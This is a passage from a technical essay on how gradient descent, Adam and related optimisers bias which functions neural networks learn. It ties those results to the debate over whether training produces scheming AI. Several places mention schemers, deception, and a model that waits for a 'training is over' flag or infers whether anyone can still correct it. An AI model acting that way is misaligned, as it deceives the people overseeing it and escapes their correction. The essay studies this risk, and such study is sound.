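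Belrose asked for an example of either a version of Solomonoff induction in which all programs have the same length or a circuit prior in which all circuits have the same size. Hubinger didn't give one in that discussion. He also acknowledged there that little good formal analysis had been written up, and that most of his own published work of this form was about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), not scheming.

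The restriction is easy, at least for programs. If the computer ignores whatever comes after the end of the program, a program of $n$ bits appears at the start of $2^{N-n}$ of the $2^N$ files that are exactly $N$ bits long. That is a share of $2^{-n}$, as before. The megabyte example is the case where $N$ is 8 million. The programs have different *effective* lengths even though the files containing them are all the same length.

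Something similar can happen in a network. In a layer of 1,000 hidden units, each with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, a unit's incoming weights don't affect the output if its outgoing weight is zero. So a function that needs only ten units can leave 99,000 incoming weights free, while one that needs all 1,000 leaves none free in this way. Both networks use the same memory and run for the same time. Running time is also fixed only for a single pass, and a language model that writes out its reasoning can make many passes. The claim that program and circuit priors do not apply to neural networks is therefore too strong.

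But even if networks can differ in effective length, that doesn't show that training prefers the shorter ones. The calculation with files treats every file as equally likely, whereas gradient descent starts from one random set of weights and follows the slope of the loss. With the usual random starting points, practically no outgoing weight is exactly zero, so units aren't divided into used and unused at the start. It's also unclear how to measure effective length. It could mean the number of units a network uses, the precision its weights need, or the length of a Python program that does the same job, and these measures could rank an aligned model and a schemer differently.

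The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. Belrose proposed using the distribution from which designers actually draw the starting weights, and Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked. But he warned that such low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception, and that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do the count effectively. Anyone who predicts schemers from a bias towards short descriptions therefore still has to say which effective length training minimises, and show that it does. Belrose and Pope must do the same for their claim that the biases of real networks point the other way.

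## What is proved about margins and norms

Theorists have proofs about margins and norms, but nobody has shown that training minimises any kind of effective length. The cleanest of these proofs concerns the *linear classifier*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. An example's *score* is that total, with the sign flipped if the right answer is "no", so a positive score means a correct answer.

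### Logistic regression

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on *linearly separable* data, where some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Their main case is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for an example with score $s$, which falls as the score rises but never reaches zero. Once every example has a positive score, doubling the weights doubles all the scores and lowers the loss again, so the weights grow without bound. The classifier's answers depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

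Soudry and colleagues proved that from any starting point, and with any fixed learning rate that is small enough, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector with the smallest L2 (Euclidean) norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually determines the direction of the weights. That direction has the largest possible margin, because the margin is the lowest score on any training example divided by the norm of the weights.

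The proof depends on how the loss behaves at high scores. An example with score $s$ pulls on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-s}$. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Once the weights double, the scores are 20 and 40, and the first pulls about 485 million times as hard. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the weights become a sum of positive multiples of those examples. Such a classifier has the widest margin. The starting weights have no lasting effect on the direction, because the weights grow until their starting values are negligible. With squared error, the weights stop at a finite point, so the starting weights still affect the result, as they did in the toy model with two weights.

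The gap between the current direction and the widest-margin direction shrinks very slowly, like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap, and halving the gap again takes a trillion steps in total.

Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a deep image classifier, which their theorem doesn't cover. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network assigns higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers, so the loss can rise even as the number of mistakes falls.

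### Deep networks have a weaker guarantee

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of deep networks. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$\Phi(c\theta; x) = c^L\,\Phi(\theta; x).$$

One example is a network of ReLU units without constant terms (biases). A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For this network, the power $L$ is the number of layers, so doubling the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. The margin of such a network is its lowest score divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the L2 norm of all its weights.

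Lyu and Li assumed that at some point the training loss becomes low enough for every training example to be correct. They worked mainly with *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, though they also covered small finite steps for smooth networks. From that point on, a slightly smoothed version of the margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

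$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that every training example has a score of at least 1.}$$

Roughly, the KKT conditions mean that no tiny change to the weights would reduce the norm, to first order, without pushing some score below 1. Weights that meet these conditions may not have the smallest possible norm, just as a point where a curve has zero slope may be the lowest point, a small dip, or a flat spot on the way down.

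Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed a training set on which a two-layer ReLU network, starting from random weights, has a fixed chance of ending at a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem that isn't even a local optimum. In their illustration, one hidden unit grows without limit while another never changes. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example receives no gradient, so its weights stay fixed even if using it would widen the margin.

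Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the smallest norm in fully connected linear networks of any depth. The claim that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data is therefore a theorem for some linear networks, but it is false in general for ReLU networks.

Even the growth of the margin is hard to see in practice. Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, and its margin reached only about 0.00018. They got it to 0.0012 by raising the learning rate as the loss fell, which drove the loss below $10^{-800}$, far lower than ordinary training reaches.

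### Three optimisers, three rules

All of this concerns gradient descent and the L2 norm. A different optimiser can be biased towards a different norm, as an example with two training points shows. Suppose the input (1, 3) has the answer "yes" and (−1, −3) has the answer "no". A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ gets both right whenever $w_1 + 3w_2$ is positive.

Three optimisers start from (0, 0). The loss always falls fastest along (1, 3), since both examples lie on that line.

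- Gradient descent follows the slope and moves along (1, 3).
- Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it moves along (1, 1).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, so it moves along (0, 1).

To compare the three rules, we scale each so that both examples have a score of exactly 1. The L∞ norm in the table is the size of the largest weight, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the weights.

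| Optimiser | Weights | L2 norm | L∞ norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Sign descent | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0.333) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Gradient descent's rule has the smallest L2 norm, sign descent's has the smallest L∞ norm, and coordinate descent's has the smallest L1 norm. The rules also give different outputs on new inputs. For (2, −1), sign descent's rule outputs "yes" and the other two output "no". For (4, −1), only coordinate descent's rule outputs "no".

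These are all cases of *steepest descent*, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. The optimisers differ in the norm they use to measure length. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that with losses like the logistic loss, steepest descent on a linear classifier finds the widest margin in its own norm. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended this to homogeneous networks trained with infinitely small steps, though the result again guarantees only KKT points.

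The loss matters too. Gunasekar and colleagues found that with squared error, steepest descent can fail to reach the smallest-norm perfect fit, even with infinitely small steps. On the one-example problem from the background section (inputs 1 and 2, answer 1), they found that natural gradient descent, a relative of gradient descent, reached different perfect fits at different learning rates.

None of these proofs uses description length. The rule (0, 1) probably has the shortest program of the three, because it ignores the first input. But coordinate descent finds it only because the second input is larger. If someone measured the second input in units ten times as big, the first example would become (1, 0.3), and coordinate descent would switch to the rule (1, 0), which ignores the second input and is about as short as (0, 1).

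The theorems for linear classifiers determine the learned rule completely, so they predict its answers even on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Goal-selection arguments need predictions of this kind. For deep networks, a list of KKT points doesn't determine a unique prediction for such inputs.

A wide margin may not be the main reason that a network predicts well. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small network that had few nonzero weights, then trained larger networks on them. Coordinate descent produced more networks that did well on new data, as one would expect from its preference for few nonzero weights, but those networks didn't always have the widest margins. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the network fitted the training data perfectly gave little of the benefit of using coordinate descent throughout. Tsilivis and colleagues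 concluded that early training seems to matter a lot, but their theorem covers only training after the network has fitted the data.

### Adam and its relatives

Developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variants. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradient stays near 0.001 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient stays near 10. This makes Adam similar to sign descent, so one might expect it to find solutions with a small L∞ norm.

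*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers on separable data, Adam converges in direction to the classifier with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to smooth homogeneous networks, but proved convergence only to KKT points of the margin-maximization problem, which may not be optimal. They assumed that the weights converge in direction and that the learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$. For a three-layer network ($L=3$), the learning rate must fall roughly ten-thousandfold over a million steps.

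With more common schedules, the preference for a small L∞ norm can disappear. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) considers learning rates that stay constant or fall slowly. In a network with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, the gradients eventually shrink so fast that the large gradients from early in training continue to dominate Adam's average of squared gradients. The relative speeds of the weights therefore become fixed at values that depend on the early part of the run. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed multiplier on each weight. It favours a wide margin under a weighted L2 norm, with a weighting that differs from run to run.

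Gronich and Vardi proved that for deep linear networks trained in this way, no squared norm can describe where Adam ends up in every run. In networks with one unit per layer, they could make Adam end up at any of a continuous range of directions on the same two training examples by changing only the starting weights. They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to tell odd digits from even ones. The L∞ margin was widest when the learning rate fell as $t^{-0.7}$, and was narrow and shrinking when the learning rate was constant.

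Which margin Adam widens also depends on two practical details. The first is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves much like ordinary gradient descent and starts to widen the L2 margin. Tsilivis and colleagues saw this change on handwritten digits, but only after the loss had fallen below $10^{-7}$, long after a typical run would have stopped. The second detail is batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam converges to the L2 rule when it uses one example at a time, but to the L∞ rule when it uses all the data at every step.

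Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each layer's weights as a whole matrix. Gronich and Vardi's paper on smooth homogeneous networks links Muon's implicit bias to the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) is about when Muon loses this bias.

AdamW is Adam with weight decay. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed that if it converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the L∞ norm. A rough calculation explains the cap. If Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, and weight decay pulls it back by 0.1 times the learning rate times the weight, the two balance when the weight reaches 10. But any weights under the cap where the loss has zero gradient also satisfy the conditions. If several perfect fits are like this, the theorem doesn't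 determine which one AdamW reaches.

### The size of the starting weights

The preferred norm can change even when the optimiser stays the same. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied linear networks simple enough to have an exact formula for the effect of the starting weights. The two-layer version multiplies input $i$ by $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, where the trained weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ all start at the same value $\alpha$. Like the toy model, it can represent any linear function, but gradient descent now acts on the $u_i$ and $v_i$.

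With squared error and infinitely small steps, training reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \alpha^2\, q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{z^2+4} + z \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

When $z$ is small, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so a large initialization leads to a solution with nearly the smallest L2 norm. When $z$ is large, $q(z)$ grows only slightly faster than $|z|$, so a small initialization leads to one with nearly the smallest L1 norm.

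Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 3 and the correct answer 1. The formula then gives final multipliers of about (0.10, 0.30) for $\alpha = 1$, (0.03, 0.32) for $\alpha = 0.1$ and (0.0015, 0.333) for $\alpha = 0.01$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the result moves from gradient descent's rule in the table towards coordinate descent's. This happens because each $u_i$ grows exponentially, and the one for the input 3 grows at three times the rate of the other. When they start smaller, they have further to grow, so the faster one gets further ahead.

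Woodworth and colleagues call the two extremes the *kernel* and *rich* regimes. In the kernel regime, a network trains like a linear model with fixed features. Woodworth and colleagues also observed the transition between the regimes in experiments with nonlinear networks, for which no such formula is available.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, dropped the idealised assumption of infinitely small steps for networks of this type with any number of layers. They proved that gradient descent with finite steps, on all the data or on random batches, still converges to the solution of a similar minimisation problem, which they relate to a weighted L1 norm. The formula replaces the real starting point with an altered one. The alteration depends on the learning rate and the whole path of training, and it vanishes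 as the steps shrink. Earlier work needed exponentially small steps to get a result like this.

A preference for small weights also favors different functions in different architectures. In the closely related network that multiplies input $i$ by $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, the sum $u_i^2 + v_i^2$ is smallest for a given $\beta_i$ when $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same magnitude, and it then equals $2|\beta_i|$. Minimizing the L2 norm of the weights therefore minimizes the L1 norm of the multipliers. In a fully connected linear network, it minimizes the L2 norm of the multipliers instead.

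### What small weights mean for a function

For one kind of nonlinear network, theorists have worked out this translation in full. Savarese and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, considered two-layer ReLU networks with a single input and an unlimited number of hidden units. They asked how small the sum of the squared weights can be if the network has to compute a given function $f$, leaving the bias terms out of the sum. The answer depends essentially on

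$$\int |f''(x)|\,dx,$$

which is the total amount by which the graph bends. A straight line has no bends. A line that rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1 has a total bend of 2, and a zigzag with 100 such turns has a total of 200.

Like frequency, total bend can rank curves differently from description length. The regular zigzag has a short program despite its total bend of 200. A curve with 100 tiny bends of random sizes at random places may have a total bend below 1, but its program is long because it has to list the size and place of every bend.

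Ongie and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, generalised the formula to functions with several inputs. Their version uses the Radon transform, which records a function's total over every flat slice through the input space, much as a CT scanner does with a body. With $d$ inputs, the formula involves about $d+1$ derivatives, so a function with many inputs has to be very smooth to have a finite norm.

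These formulas give the smallest weights that could compute a function, but the counterexample by Vardi and colleagues shows that training sometimes doesn't find them. Chizat and Bach did prove a margin result in 2020 for infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth units, using a norm on functions instead of weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for the deep networks behind language models.

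### How far language models are from the theorems

Language models meet the assumption about the loss function but not most of the others. They train on the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two possible answers. Soudry and colleagues cover this loss, as do Lyu and Li.

The training data aren't separable in any practical sense. "I went to the" can come before "shop" or "park", and if both appear in the data, no weights can give each the highest score after that context. Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so a large enough model might fit every continuation, but a pretraining run that sees most of its data once stops long before then. Fine-tuning for several passes on a small dataset comes closer to fitting every continuation.

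The biggest problem is probably time, because the margin theorems start to apply only once the network has fitted all its training data, and even a linear model then approaches its limit slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$. A real model's preferences might still resemble those in the limit, but experiments would have to show this, because the theorems don't imply it.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, aren't homogeneous either, because they contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, the result with a skip connection is $x + wx$. Doubling $w$ gives $x + 2wx$, which isn't the original result multiplied by a fixed power of two. Lyu and Li saw margins grow in networks with bias terms, which aren't homogeneous, so the behaviour may extend beyond the networks their proof covers. They left a proof for such networks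 as an open problem.

Small learning rates may matter less, at least for simple models. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists extensions of the theorem by Soudry and colleagues, all for logistic regression, that cover non-separable data, random batches and arbitrarily large learning rates. For deep networks trained with Adam, *Watch Your Step* shows that the learning-rate schedule can determine whether training favours any fixed norm.

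The theorems also assume a fixed set of examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the data change as the agent learns. The maze agents that learned to go for yellow objects were trained this way, as are many of the systems that goal-selection arguments are about.

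## What is proved about rank, frequency and degree

Theorists have also proved results about the rank, frequencies and polynomial degree of the function a network learns. The work on rank began as an attempt to show that training minimises a particular norm, but led to a proof that training sometimes doesn't minimise any norm.

### Filling in a matrix

Suppose a table has a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and most of the ratings are missing. *Matrix factorisation* can fill the gaps by writing the whole table as a product of two matrices, $W = W_2W_1$, and running gradient descent on the entries of both until the product matches the known ratings. This is a two-layer linear network. If the two factors are large enough, their product can be any matrix, so the architecture doesn't force the rank to be low.

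In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues trained a network to recover a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, but gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights still recovered the matrix well.

Gunasekar and colleagues proposed an explanation based on *singular values*, the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the *nuclear norm* is their sum. They conjectured that as the step size and starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute (multiplying them in either order gives the same result) and training starts from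 a small multiple of the identity matrix. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) extended the theorem to products of any number of matrices. But they suspected that the conjecture was false in general, and that replacing the nuclear norm with another norm would not fix it.

### An example where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved them right with a 2-by-2 matrix. Three entries are known and the fourth, $x$, is free:

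$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where both singular values are 1. At $x = 100$ the singular values are about 100.01 and 0.01, so the nuclear norm is about fifty times as large, but the matrix is very close to rank 1. It never has rank 1, because its determinant is $x \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$ for every $x$, and a 2-by-2 matrix of rank 1 has determinant zero.

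Razin and Cohen assumed infinitely small steps and layers that start out balanced in size. Under those conditions the determinant of the product never changes sign during training. With the usual random starting weights, it starts out positive half the time. In those runs the four entries always satisfy

$$w_{11}w_{22} > w_{12}w_{21}.$$

As the network fits the data, the right-hand side approaches 1 and $w_{22}$ approaches 0, so $w_{11}$ has to grow without limit. It must be about 100 when $w_{22}$ is 0.01, and about 1,000 when $w_{22}$ is 0.001. Every norm of a matrix goes to infinity when one of its entries does, so every norm of this matrix goes to infinity. Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

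The theorem doesn't cover the half of runs that start with a negative determinant. It also assumes that training drives the loss to zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for two layers and a special starting point. Their experiments with ordinary finite steps showed the growth, most clearly with three or more layers. Growth without limit depends on the known zero being exact. If that entry were 0.01, $x = 100$ would give a perfect fit of rank 1, and the growth could stop there.

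*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives an example in which nothing goes to infinity. Its 4-by-4 matrix can be fit perfectly with rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, or with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Training from a vanishingly small start converges to the rank-1 fit.

So is rank what training minimises? Even in matrix factorisation, that depends on which entries are known. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, compared matrices such as these, where stars mark the missing entries:

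$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & \star \\ 3 & 4 & \star \\ \star & \star & 5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & \star \\ 3 & 4 & \star \\ 6 & \star & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, the 5 shares no row or column with any other known entry. Training therefore splits into two separate problems and finds a fit with the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. Adding the 6 connects the two parts, and training then finds a fit of the lowest rank. Bai and colleagues proved the nuclear-norm result for disconnected blocks whose entries are all known. For connected entries, the evidence is mostly experimental, though they also proved that a condition on the course of training guarantees the lowest rank. With other disconnected patterns, training minimised neither rank nor nuclear norm.

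### Rank in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear function isn't a matrix, so it needs its own definition of rank. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, defined the *bottleneck rank* as the smallest number of intermediate values from which a function's output can be computed. If a function of 50 inputs can be computed by first reducing them to four numbers and then using only those four to get the output, its bottleneck rank is at most 4.

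Jacot considered the smallest squared weight norm with which a fully connected network with ReLU or similar units can compute a given function. As the network gets deeper, this norm divided by the number of layers converges to a limit. The limit is at most the function's bottleneck rank and at least the rank of its matrix of partial derivatives at any point. In a very deep network, most layers can carry the intermediate values forward unchanged. Each of these layers adds to the squared norm an amount equal to the number of values it carries, and the layers that transform the values contribute a negligible share of the total.

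Bottleneck rank is a poor proxy for description length, because the parts of the function before and after the bottleneck can be arbitrarily complicated without changing the rank. For example, every non-constant function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of exactly 1.

For the same reason, a function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set by mapping all the inputs onto a line and then assigning the right answer to each point. Extremely deep networks with the smallest possible weights should therefore learn something close to rank 1, even when the true function has a higher rank. Jacot never saw gradient descent do this. In one experiment, a 13-layer network with a penalty on its weights learned a rank-4 function from 500 examples, and its middle layers ended up with a rank of about 4. Jacot suggests that training probably gets stuck in one of many local minima. That helps here,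 but it means the theorem about the smallest weights doesn't predict the result.

Weight decay may not be necessary for a bias toward low rank. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) proves that depth alone biases a simplified model of a classifier toward low rank. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that when a deep ReLU network starts training with weights near zero, the weights first move away from zero in a direction of bottleneck rank 1, and conjectures that the rank then rises in steps.

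Skip connections weaken Jacot's argument because they carry values forward without using any weights. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) still finds a preference for low bottleneck rank in networks with skip connections, but only for some hyperparameter settings. This result doesn't cover transformers, which also have skip connections.

### Low frequencies come first

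Rahaman and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the lowest-frequency wave had a tenth of the amplitude of the highest-frequency one.

The standard explanation uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is

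$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on one input moves the network's output on the other. In very wide networks with a suitable start, the kernel hardly changes during training, so one can work out the whole course of training from it.

Two nearby training inputs might each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. If the network's outputs are too low on both, correcting one also helps correct the other, and the errors shrink at a rate of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. If one output is too low and the other too high, each correction mostly undoes the other, and the rate is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The network therefore learns what the two answers have in common 19 times as fast as it learns the difference between them.

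The numbers 1.9 and 0.1 are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. With more examples, the error splits into more patterns, and pattern $k$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, where $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. Smooth patterns usually have the large eigenvalues, because a training step on one input moves the outputs on nearby inputs in the same direction. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao et al., 2019) made this rigorous for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the patterns are spherical harmonics (the sphere's version of sine waves). Learning lower frequencies takes fewer steps, fewer examples and a narrower network.

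The size of the effect depends on the architecture. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall polynomially with frequency in ReLU networks and exponentially in networks with perfectly smooth units.

So far this is only about speed, and a network that trains for long enough will also fit the high frequencies in its data. But the eigenvalues also affect which perfect fit it reaches. In the kernel regime with squared error, a network whose outputs start at zero ends at the fit with the smallest value of

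$$\sum_k \frac{c_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the function. High-frequency patterns have small eigenvalues, so they are expensive. This is another smallest-norm theorem, with a norm that happens to penalise high frequencies. It applies when the kernel stays fixed, and *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, accordingly describes the kernel explanation as one for certain situations. Networks that learn new features during training change their kernel as they go.

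### The lowest-degree fit

For functions of yes-or-no inputs, the counterpart of frequency is *Fourier degree*. If each input is $+1$ or $-1$, there is exactly one way to write a function as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3).$$

The degree is the number of inputs in the largest product, which here is 3.

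*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies what networks do on a kind of input that never appears in training. This is close to the question that goal-selection arguments raise, and few theorems address it. In the simplest case, the correct answer is $x_1x_2$, but $x_1$ is always 1 in training. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ then fit the data equally well but give opposite answers when $x_1$ is $-1$.

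Abbe and colleagues predict that the network will learn $x_2$. More generally, they predict the *minimum-degree interpolator*. This is the perfect fit with the least total squared weight on products of the highest degree, with ties broken by the next-highest degree, and so on. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote $-1$ in training, the minimum-degree fit to the majority vote is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

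It has degree 2 and is right on every vote in the training data. When voters 1 and 2 vote $-1$ and voter 3 votes $+1$, it returns voter 3's choice.

The prediction has been proved for three kinds of model. The most general proof covers random-features models, which are two-layer networks that train only the last layer. It applies when the answer depends on only a few of a very large number of inputs. With $d$ inputs, representing a product of $k$ of them with random features requires a squared weight norm of order $d^k$, so the smallest-norm fit avoids products of many inputs. The effect is weaker with ReLU units. The other two proofs cover diagonal and two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, and only the case where a single input never varies.

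The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained small ones on functions of 15 inputs, and the results came very close to the minimum-degree fits. One of their targets pits degree against description length. It places the 15 inputs in a ring and adds up the products of every three neighbours, which takes one short line of code. The training data never had $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ all equal to $-1$. The minimum-degree fit replaces the product $x_0x_1x_2$ with

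$$1 - (x_0 + x_1 + x_2) + (x_0x_1 + x_0x_2 + x_1x_2)$$

and leaves the other 14 products alone. This breaks the symmetry of the ring, and a program for it has to include the exception. The transformer learned the version with the exception. Abbe and colleagues themselves treat the two measures as rivals, and suggest that a preference for short descriptions would often suit reasoning tasks better.

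The rule has exceptions. Ordinary multi-layer networks kept part of the higher-degree solution, and large learning rates could make them keep more. Transformers with causal attention, in which each position can see only earlier ones (as in most language models), usually followed the rule. In one exception, the target was $x_0x_1$ and $x_0$ was always 1. The learned function was about 45% $x_1$ and 55% $x_0x_1$ when the network had no explicit information about position. With that information, the share of $x_0x_1$ fell to 17%.

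The preference can also disappear when there are few irrelevant inputs. Abbe and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who trained transformers to report whether all the inputs were true. The transformers didn't learn the minimum-degree fit. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the transformers had learned the shortest program in RASP-L, a small language for the kind of computation transformers do. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case, since in their own tests a modest number of irrelevant inputs brought the minimum-degree fit back.

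*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a learner that minimises degree also ignores any input that never varied in training. If one input were a flag that meant "training is over", such a learner would never depend on it. This is evidence against a schemer that waits for such a flag, but much weaker evidence against one that works out from ordinary, varied inputs whether anyone can still correct it.

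### Transformers and sensitivity

A related measure is *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) describes it as a discrete version of smoothness and notes that, for yes-or-no functions, it is polynomially related to Fourier degree. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer. A transformer can represent parity with the right weights, but in practice training does not produce them.

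*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so a transformer with random weights almost surely doesn't compute it. The same is true of the function that outputs the first bit, which has degree 1 and a very short program, because flipping that bit always changes the output.

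Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", which is stronger than what they proved. Their theorem is about random weights, and they rely on experiments and an analogy with Bayesian inference to extend it to trained weights. In the experiments, transformers learned the first-bit function reliably at moderate lengths and also learned majority, but failed on parity.

The theorem applies only to inputs that are long enough. For a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, it can't take effect until the length passes 200 bits, because at shorter lengths it would guarantee more insensitive inputs than there are inputs in total. The proof also sets to zero a small constant that real transformers use to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that with the constant included, no transformer with bounded weights can compute any non-constant function with a fixed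 margin at every length. In that case the theory can't distinguish parity from majority, though the two clearly differ in training.

The preference for low sensitivity can lead a transformer to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines transformers trained on inputs with random errors. The function that best predicts the output from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function, and transformers tend to learn something close to this best predictor. Across 3,200 random functions, transformers did worse when the gap in sensitivity between the two functions was larger.

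### Parity against a linear sum

The table compares two functions of 20 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, to show how far these measures are from description length. The first function, parity, is the product of the inputs. The second is the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by its own arbitrary 30-bit coefficient. For sensitivity, the table uses a version that works for numerical outputs. After the function is rescaled to have a variance of 1, this version is the sum of the squared changes from flipping each input, divided by four and averaged over all $2^{20}$ input combinations.

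| Measure | Product of 20 inputs | Linear sum |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | A few dozen characters of code | About 600 bits for the coefficients alone |
| Circuit size | 19 XOR gates | Many more (about 3,000 in a simple design) |
| Fourier degree | 20 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 20 | 1 |
| Bottleneck rank | 1 | 1 |

Description length and circuit size favour the product, degree and sensitivity favour the linear sum, and bottleneck rank can't tell them apart.

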